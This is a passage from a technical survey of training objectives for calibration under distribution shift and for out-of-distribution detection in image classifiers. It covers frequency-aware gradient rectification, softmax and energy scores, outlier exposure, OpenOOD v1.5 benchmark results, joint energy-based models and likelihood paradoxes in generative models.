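Adding the penalty to NoisyMix changed accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 by only 0.25 points. On distorted CIFAR-100, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.88% to 12.95%. Accuracy there fell from 71.60% to 71.46%, compared with 49.40% for the network trained without mixing.

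DRO-Augment therefore reverses much of the increase in calibration error that NoisyMix causes. On clean images, though, the network trained with DRO-Augment still has more than twice the ECE of the one trained without mixing. NoisyMix's ECE was nearly the same on clean and distorted images, which suggests a general error in confidence, probably underconfidence from blended labels. A temperature fitted on clean data might remove this error on both kinds of images, but this is untested because the comparison uses raw ECE.

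### Training on images without fine detail

Frequency-aware Gradient Rectification (FGR) perturbs inputs based on a guess about what natural shifts change, rather than searching for the worst case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, argue that shifts mostly affect fine detail, such as texture and noise, while leaving outlines intact. In each epoch, they pass some of the training images through a low-pass filter. The filter works like strong JPEG compression, dividing each image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and discarding much of the fine detail in each block.

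Filtering alone makes the network underconfident on ordinary images. FGR therefore computes two gradients at every step: g, from a variant of focal loss on the mixed set of images, and c, from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered ones. If they conflict (g·c < 0), it removes the conflicting part of g:

$$g' = g-\frac{g\cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c$$

For example, if g = (1, −1) and c = (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). To a first approximation, a small enough step in this direction does not raise the calibration loss on the training images, but this guarantee does not extend to other images.

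On CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5% on clean images and 9.8% on distorted ones. The correction alone gave 2.2% and 18.6%, and full FGR gave 0.7% and 6.8%, so both parts improve calibration. The next table compares FGR with other methods on shifted data, including AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly distorted images. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE before and after temperature scaling, in percent.

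| | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, distorted | Office-Home, unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.1; 23.5 → 17.2 | 48.4; 41.2 → 13.3 | 34.2; 36.5 → 15.1 |
| Focal loss variant | 70.2; 16.2 → 15.1 | 50.2; 10.0 → 8.8 | 34.2; 22.9 → 14.5 |
| AugMix | 82.5; 11.0 → 8.5 | 59.9; 16.1 → 7.8 | – |
| FGR | 75.1; 9.0 → 9.9 | 52.7; 8.5 → 7.6 | 34.0; 20.4 → 13.9 |

Before scaling, FGR has the lowest ECE in all three columns. After scaling, its ECE on Office-Home is only about one point below that of cross-entropy, down from 16 points. AugMix is the better choice for distorted CIFAR-10, with a lower ECE after scaling and seven points more accuracy. But its advantage depends on the test images resembling the distorted images it trains on. On tissue slides from a new hospital, AugMix's accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 86.8% for cross-entropy.

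Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.36% for FGR on those slides in the main comparison and 1.14% in a later experiment. Cross-entropy had an ECE of 12.23% before scaling and 6.18% after, but plain mixup already reached 2.62% before scaling and 2.05% after. FGR's effect on the slides also varied with the architecture. Among pretrained transformers, it raised one network's accuracy from 82.7% to 91.5% and lowered another's from 82.4% to 76.0%.

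## Training to reject anomalous inputs

The objectives covered so far are meant to improve predictions on inputs from known classes. Others are meant to help a network recognise inputs from outside those classes, either by changing how it represents the classes or by training it on examples of outliers. Several of these objectives improve anomaly rejection over cross-entropy on small datasets, but on ImageNet an ordinary network with a well-chosen anomaly score has usually done at least as well. Training on outliers helps most when the test anomalies resemble them, and on small images it can lower accuracy under distribution shift by ten or more points.

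### The softmax baseline

The simplest anomaly score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest probability that the network gives to any class:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The lesion photo with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets a score of 0.33. The score needs no extra training and works fairly well. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88% for near anomalies with a CIFAR-10 network and 76% with an ImageNet network. AUROC is the chance that an anomaly scores higher than an ordinary input.

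Training with cross-entropy does not guarantee that a network will be less confident on anomalous inputs. The loss depends only on the training examples, so two networks with the same loss can behave differently on other inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives an example with two input features, x₁ and x₂, which both have a standard deviation of 1. The label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier therefore ignores x₂ and is as confident about the input (1, 1000) as about (1, 0), although the first lies a thousand standard deviations from the data.

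A model's confidence can even rise as inputs move farther from the training data. If the logits are proportional to the input, making the input ten times larger turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 20, 10 and 0, which raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.99995. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that neural networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

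Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no score computed from an ordinary classifier can reliably detect anomalous inputs, because the classifier only needs features that separate its own classes. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Such scores can also wrongly flag an ordinary photo that shows several known objects, because the classifier should have low confidence in any single label. They tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of anomalies. With maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of the anomalies on average. Their argument rules out guaranteed detection, but these scores may still be useful in practice.

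### Distances and rankings instead of probabilities

Some objectives train the network to place each image at a point f(x) in a space where distance reflects similarity. Prototype loss gives every class k a central point m_k and turns squared distances D into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\tau D(f(x),\,m_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau D(f(x),\,m_j)}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y + \lambda\, D(f(x), m_y)$$

The number τ controls how sharply the probabilities change with distance, and the second term of the loss pulls each image towards the prototype of its class.

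Triplet loss has no prototypes. It compares an image a with an image p of the same class and an image n of a different one:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; D(f(a), f(p)) - D(f(a), f(n)) + \alpha\big)$$

Suppose a melanoma photo is at a squared distance of 0.5 from another melanoma photo and 1.2 from a mole photo. With a margin α of 1, the loss is 0.3, and it reaches zero once the squared distance to the mole photo is at least 1.5.

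Average-precision loss works with rankings. For each class, it sorts the images by their score for that class and computes

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \frac{\text{rank of } i \text{ among members of the class}}{\text{rank of } i \text{ among all images}}$$

where P is the set of images that belong to the class. If the order is melanoma, mole, melanoma, the two fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the melanoma loss is 0.17. Only the order counts, so the loss gives the network no reason to produce calibrated probabilities.

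The softmax in the prototype loss discards how far an input is from the classes overall, which could otherwise help detect anomalies that land far from every class. With τ = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a confidence of 0.71, and so do squared distances of 101, 102 and 104.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared the three losses with cross-entropy. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's classes), and chose the training settings by in-distribution validation accuracy. Each cell shows accuracy, then AUROC for near and far anomalies, in percent.

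| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95; 88.23; 90.98 | 77.10; 80.94; 80.46 | 86.66; 83.54; 91.16 |
| Average precision | 94.93; 88.80; 92.34 | 77.21; 79.32; 77.68 | 86.71; 82.47; 90.54 |
| Prototypes | 95.06; 87.87; 91.28 | 78.18; 79.95; 79.85 | 86.07; 80.78; 89.73 |
| Triplets | 93.56; 88.85; 92.25 | 69.00; 76.95; 80.50 | 68.12; 74.44; 84.70 |

Average precision and triplets were slightly better than cross-entropy at rejecting anomalies on CIFAR-10. On the two datasets with more classes, cross-entropy was best on near anomalies and either best or practically tied on far ones. Genç and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variation between runs, but only to compare methods next to each other in the ranking. For near anomalies, applying the same test to their published means and standard deviations confirms the small leads over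 cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and cross-entropy's leads on the other two datasets.

The main limit of the comparison is that the anomaly score differed between objectives. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, and average-precision networks used the entropy of their softmax probabilities. Cross-entropy and prototype networks used either MSP or entropy, whichever worked better on a separate set of validation anomalies, so their score was also selected from two options instead of one.

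The choice of score can matter more than these differences. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour score to an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Its AUROC was 90.6% on near anomalies and 93.0% on far ones, higher than every CIFAR-10 result in the table above, so the triplet network's lead on CIFAR-10 may come from its score. The score is a less likely explanation for the triplet network's nine-point deficit on ImageNet-200, because switching the ordinary network from MSP to nearest neighbours lowered the near AUROC by only 1.8 points. The triplet network was also 18 points less accurate, which suggests it had not learned the 200 classes well.

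### Normalising the logits

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes cross-entropy's reward for ever larger logits by dividing the logits by their overall length during training:

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}}, \qquad \|z\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k z_k^2}$$

Doubling all the logits leaves this loss unchanged, so the network can lower it only by changing the proportions between the logits. The constant τ sets how confident the normalised predictions can become.

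### Training on outliers

A more direct approach is to show the network what it should reject. Outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds a second set of images x′ that belong to none of the classes and pushes the predictions on them towards equal probabilities:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

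If the three-class skin network assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to a photo of a dog, the second term is 1.41. Its minimum is ln 3 = 1.10, which occurs when each diagnosis has a probability of one third. The method resembles adding texture photos to a calibration set, except that it changes the whole network instead of one temperature.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks for ten epochs with λ = 0.5. For the small-image networks, they took anomalous training images from a large web collection and removed any that appear in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset, they used images from thousands of other ImageNet classes. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning, averaged over several kinds of test anomalies and ten runs.

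| Network trained on | AUROC (%) | Ordinary images flagged when catching 95% of anomalies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 → 97.8 | 34.9 → 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 → 87.9 | 62.7 → 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 → 92.2 | 66.3 → 14.0 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 66.5 → 90.6 | 63.5 → 28.2 |

The gains extended to some anomalies that looked nothing like the outliers used in training. A network for classifying house numbers, fine-tuned with natural photos as outliers, learned to reject emojis and letters from street signs. Hendrycks and colleagues also report better calibration when part of the test data is anomalous. Since no class is right for an anomaly, any drop in confidence on it reduces the calibration error, so this result is weak evidence of better calibration on the known classes.

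#### The energy score

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues propose a score that also uses their size, the energy:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

Energy is the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and higher energy indicates an anomaly. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give −12.4, although the softmax confidence is 0.67 in both cases. In an example from "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on an ordinary photo and 0.99 on a house number, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

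"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so that rare inputs have high energy. Cross-entropy does not enforce this, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy by that amount but leaves its loss unchanged. Any link between energy and density therefore depends on how the network happens to learn.

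To create a gap deliberately, Liu and colleagues add a margin loss to cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

The margin m_in is lower than m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, for example, a training image with an energy of −15 adds 8² = 64 to the loss, and an outlier with the same energy adds 10² = 100.

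On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, an ordinary network accepted 51.0% of anomalies with MSP and 33.0% with the energy score. Fine-tuning on outliers reduced this to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the margin loss. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that the margin loss accepted fewer anomalies than outlier exposure with one set of outliers (3.6% against 6.6%) but more with another (19.4% against 11.6%).

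*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves what the margin loss teaches a network that minimises it perfectly. The energy becomes

$$E^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} - (m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})\, P(\text{training set} \mid x)$$

where the probability is that x came from the training set and not from the outlier set. The network is in effect a classifier that tells these two sets apart. For an image that resembles neither, the loss sets no target.

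#### Synthetic outliers

Real outliers are not always available, and crude substitutes don't work. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other anomalies. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) creates outliers among the network's internal features instead. As *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it, VOS estimates the distribution of each class's features and draws outliers from its unlikely regions. With a normal distribution for each class, this means sampling

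$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma) \quad \text{and keeping } v \text{ only if its density is below } \varepsilon$$

A later version, NPOS, does not assume a normal distribution. *BootOOD* (2025) also makes artificial outliers from the features of known classes. Its rationale is that real outlier collections may miss the relevant anomalies or come from the wrong domain, especially when the anomalies differ from known classes only in fine details.

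MixOE stretches a real outlier set further by blending its images with training images, much as mixup does. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the aim as low confidence on the blends and high confidence on the original training images. The blended image and label are

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}$$

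so confidence should fall gradually as an image becomes more like an outlier.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 found

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method on the smaller datasets and used a single ResNet-50 per method on the full ImageNet. They tuned the detectors on validation anomalies whose classes do not appear in the test set. The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the strongest methods. The methods in the first four rows apply a score to an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy.

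| | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (removes most late-layer activations first) | 75.3 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| RotPred (also learns to predict image rotation) | 92.7 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
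| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 89.0 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, RotPred and LogitNorm beat every score applied to an ordinary network. LogitNorm reached 96.7% on far anomalies, compared with 93.5% for the best of those scores. On ImageNet, ASH on an ordinary network clearly beat both RotPred and LogitNorm. No method was best everywhere, and ASH did far worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet result may be unfair to the training methods. Where no official network existed, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs instead of training from scratch. They also compared combinations of an objective and a score, much as Genç and colleagues did, so their table doesn't show how a LogitNorm network would do with a score as strong as ASH.

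Training with synthetic outliers helped little. VOS scored 87.7% on near anomalies for CIFAR-10 and 82.5% for ImageNet-200, almost the same as the plain energy score on an ordinary network. On ImageNet-200, NPOS scored 94.5% on far anomalies, the highest of any method without added data augmentation, but only 79.4% on near anomalies, compared with 83.3% for MSP.

Data augmentation sometimes helped, and it helped more with a good detection score. AugMix raised the near AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH, the best result in the benchmark. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.6%. On ImageNet-200, however, four of the six augmentations lowered the near AUROC with MSP. Adding mixup as an extra loss term raised the near AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP but lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH. An augmentation therefore needs testing with the score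 that will be used.

### When the outliers resemble the test

Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100 it scored 88.3%, eight points above MSP. If the training outliers and the test anomalies share classes, detecting the anomalies is ordinary supervised learning. The first version of OpenOOD had this flaw, but version 1.5 requires separate classes. Its outliers for the CIFAR networks come from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the anomaly test sets.

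Training outliers can resemble test anomalies even when their classes are separate. One of the near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, also consists of shrunken ImageNet photos, and Zhang and colleagues think this similarity explains outlier exposure's high score on CIFAR-100's near anomalies. On CIFAR-100's far anomalies, which look quite different, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, and several methods trained without outliers did better. On ImageNet-200's far anomalies, it was slightly worse than MSP. On CIFAR-10's far anomalies, however, it scored 96.0% against 90.7% for MSP, so its benefit is not limited to anomalies that resemble the training outliers.

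Li, Lu and colleagues tested the role of similarity more directly. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. This is what one would expect from the theorem about energy margins, because training a network to separate two sets does not determine how it treats inputs outside both.

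Newer methods have not removed this dependence. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn one set of feature directions, U_in, that describes the training images and another, U_aux, that describes the outliers. Written so that higher means more anomalous, their score compares how badly each set reconstructs a new image's features:

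$$s(x) = \|z_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^{\top}z_{\text{in}}\|^2 - \|z_{\text{aux}} - U_{\text{aux}}U_{\text{aux}}^{\top}z_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

Here z_in and z_aux are the image's normalised features, measured from each group's average. An anomaly unlike both groups may have large errors in both terms, which can cancel. Shen and colleagues describe the outliers as a stand-in for anomalies that nobody can collect in advance.

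A stricter test can at least measure how well a method detects anomalies unlike its training outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses only far outliers in training when it tests on near anomalies, and vice versa. For image classifiers, a similar check would be to report results separately for anomalies from the same source as the training outliers and for those from other sources.

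### Rejecting anomalies and accepting shifted data

Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs may also make it unsure about familiar inputs in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured this by adding random noise to ordinary test images. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy on the noisy images, then the percentage of anomalies accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

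| Training data and outliers | Cross-entropy | Outlier exposure | DUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet | 87.4; 42.0 | 72.6; 6.6 | 88.0; 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 597 ImageNet classes | 87.4; 42.0 | 80.5; 11.6 | 87.9; 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100, shrunken ImageNet | 56.0; 74.6 | 45.5; 22.3 | 56.3; 12.5 |
| ImageNet-200, the other 800 classes | 74.8; 58.2 | 74.8; 53.6 | 75.6; 49.1 |

On the small images, outlier exposure lowered accuracy under noise by 7 to 15 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar loss in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy on shifted data fell by over 10%.

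Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound on the cross-entropy under shift:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{shifted}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalies}}\big[L_{\text{OE}} - \ln K\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

L_OE is the outlier-exposure term, whose minimum is ln K, and C is a constant. The distance d is small if networks of this kind must treat shifted images and anomalies alike. As training moves L_OE towards its minimum, the middle term shrinks and the bound rises. But the bound is on cross-entropy, which also rises when a network keeps the right answer and becomes less confident, so the bound alone does not explain why accuracy fell. Networks tend to be overconfident under shift, so some loss of confidence could even improve calibration.

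The choice of outliers is a plausible explanation. According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors tend to learn superficial differences between datasets. If shrunken ImageNet photos differ from CIFAR photos in sharpness or texture, a network can use those differences to spot outliers. Noise also changes sharpness and texture. On ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the same collection as the training images, so the network can't use this shortcut. Accuracy fell negligibly there, but rejection also improved only slightly.

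The results also depend on the weight λ. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, the network trained without outliers had an error of 9.6% on noisy images and accepted 35.2% of anomalies. Training with outliers at a λ of 0.0005 raised the error to 13.6% and lowered accepted anomalies to 8.4%. At the usual λ of 0.5, the error was 18.5% and the network accepted 5.6% of anomalies. A thousandth of the usual weight therefore gave most of the reduction in accepted anomalies, with less than half of the increase in error.

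Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a remedy, DUL, which gives the network a separate measure of unfamiliarity. Fine-tuning raises this measure on outliers and penalises any change in the class probabilities. DUL avoided the loss of accuracy in all four comparisons. Adding the same penalty to the energy margin loss also restored accuracy under noise, from 79.0% to 87.5%, while the share of anomalies accepted rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure removed most of the benefit, because outlier exposure trains the network to give outliers equal class probabilities. These figures are for one kind of noise, so they don't show how DUL handles a new camera or drawing style.

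Scores that leave the network unchanged avoid this drawback. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that its method and similar ones, which adjust a trained network's activations, matched the original network's average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images.

#### The full-spectrum test

A network may classify shifted images correctly but still flag them as anomalies, which lowers its score on the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5. The shifted images are distorted images, paintings and other renditions, and newly collected photos. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, with MSP falling from 76.0% to 60.8%.

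The overall AUROC understates the drop on shifted images, because the test includes 45,000 ordinary images alongside about 50,000 shifted ones. It is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups, so the figure for the shifted images alone must be about 47%. MSP was therefore slightly more likely to flag a shifted image of a known class than a near anomaly.

MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. AugMix helped again, raising MSP to 63.1% and another score, SHE, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result on near anomalies. It made almost no difference to SHE on far anomalies. In the 2026 comparison of activation-adjusting methods, a version of ASH did best on the full-spectrum test.

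Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept these images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should catch shifts that make the task impossible, even when the true class is still on the list. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats shifted images as inputs to detect, because the network's answers on them may be unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a detector should accept mildly shifted images, such as those from another hospital, because users usually want an answer and not a warning.

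The benchmark's accuracy figures support part of the objection. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the standard images correctly but only 54.4% of the combined set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. A detector that accepts every shifted image therefore lets through wrong answers on nearly two-thirds of them. For a user who wants to avoid errors, selective risk on a mixture of ordinary, shifted and anomalous inputs is a better test, because accepting a shifted image counts in the detector's favour only if the network classifies it correctly.

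## Generative, energy-based and evidential objectives

Generative and energy-based objectives train a network to model what ordinary inputs look like, and evidential objectives train it to output how much evidence it has for each class. In principle, either approach could detect unfamiliar inputs without training on examples of outliers. But models of the inputs can fail badly at detecting anomalies, and the certainty an evidential network learns depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The clearest benefit so far is that generative classifiers often rely less on spurious features.

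### What changes when a model learns the inputs

An ordinary classifier learns only p(y | x), while a generative model learns the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which one can split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The density p(x) should be high for images like those in the training set. A skin-lesion model should assign a low density to a photo of a dog, however confident its softmax is. The term p(x | y) describes what each class looks like, and a model that has learned p(x | y) can classify an image by finding the class that makes the image most likely.

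### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read a classifier's logits z as a model of the joint distribution:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here E is the same energy used as an anomaly score. The constant Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible images, which is infeasible to compute, but dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax. Adding 10 to every logit of one image leaves its softmax unchanged but makes the image about 22,000 times as likely under the joint model.

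The training loss for an image x with label y is

$$L = -\ln p(y \mid x) + E(x) - E(\hat{x})$$

where x̂ is an image sampled from the model itself. The first term is cross-entropy. The others lower the energy of the real image and raise the energy of the generated one, and they balance out once the two kinds of image are equally likely under the model. To generate x̂, one starts from an earlier sample and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, with a little random noise ξ:

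$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t - a\,\nabla E(\hat{x}_t) + \sigma\,\xi_t$$

Grathwohl and colleagues kept a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and restarted 5% of the chains from pure noise. They took 20 sampling steps per training update. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly 20 times as much.

On CIFAR-100, the joint model reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the same network trained with cross-entropy alone. The cross-entropy network was very overconfident, while the joint model was almost perfectly calibrated. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that their method needs no held-out calibration data, but they did not compare it with temperature scaling, so it is unclear whether the joint model would be better calibrated than a temperature-scaled network.

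The table shows how well models trained on CIFAR-10 detect other images, measured by AUROC. "Steepness" is how quickly the log-density changes around an image, and Glow is a different type of generative model.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Joint model, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
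| Joint model, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, steepness | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The joint model did much better than the ordinary network on faces, slightly better on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on house numbers. But on all three, its learned density, which an ordinary classifier lacks, was a worse score than its softmax confidence.

#### Why training collapses

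Occasionally, a sample from the buffer has far higher energy than the rest. Its gradient is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and the resulting update can ruin the network. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients and ignoring unusual samples, but found no such fix that worked without hurting performance. Lowering the learning rate or taking more sampling steps helped but slowed training. They often just restarted from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed.

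*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in two runs with 40 sampling steps, the number that had stabilised the original runs. Accuracy matched the original, at 92.88%, but both runs collapsed late in training, as did two runs with a modified sampler. In the two runs where the collapse was logged, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one epoch.

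Anomaly detection was also erratic before the collapse. The density's AUROC on house numbers ranged from 0.42 to 0.57 during one run and from 0.34 to 0.61 during the other, compared with the published 0.67, so a single published figure may depend heavily on the seed and checkpoint. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a separately trained generator, and researchers have tested them almost only on images.

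### Why anomalies can look more likely than the training data

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tends to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the kind of photo it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) had reported a much stronger version of this problem in Glow. Glow is a flow model, which turns images into noise through reversible steps, so it can compute an image's density exactly.

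A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photos but 2.39 on photos of house numbers, where lower means more likely. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model rated a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photo. Images of a single colour were more likely still, at 0.59 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothes likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

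Part of the explanation is an identity for the average log-density of test inputs from a distribution q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q)$$

The first term penalises a mismatch between q and the model. The second rewards inputs with low entropy, meaning little variety. Suppose a model perfectly fits training data that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those data have an average log-density of −1.42 under the model. Data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have a higher average, −1.04, because their lower entropy adds 0.69 and the mismatch subtracts only 0.32.

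Images of house numbers are a similar case, since their average pixel values are close to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that this difference should lead a simplified version of Glow to assign house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, whatever its parameters. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as this account predicts.

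*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that a detector should check whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and treat a likelihood that is too high as suspicious. High density is a poor guide because typical samples may not lie where density is highest. In a 3,072-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. The paper's typicality test detected the anomalies in several of the difficult cases.

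*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains why the models never generate the images to which they assign such high likelihood. Probability is density times volume, so a region with a huge density can still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on a flat sheet and one millionth on a line far away. The sheet is about one unit long and wide, and a ten-millionth of a unit thick. The line is about one unit long, and a ten-millionth of a unit wide and thick. The density on the line is then ten times that on the sheet, yet only one sample in a million comes from the line.

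Simple images resemble the line because they vary in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of such directions around each input, and accept the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. Their detector matched or beat the best earlier ones that used the same generative models. To explain why the high-density region would contain house numbers in particular, they cite earlier evidence that flow models rely too heavily on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which very different photos can share.

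In theory, the best test divides the density under the training distribution by the density under the distribution of anomalies. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that using the first density alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread uniformly. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the unknown second density, such as a model of background statistics. Choosing a substitute requires guessing what the anomalies will be like, which is also the difficulty with outlier exposure. *Resultant* (2024) considers the root cause unresolved.

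### Generative classifiers under shift

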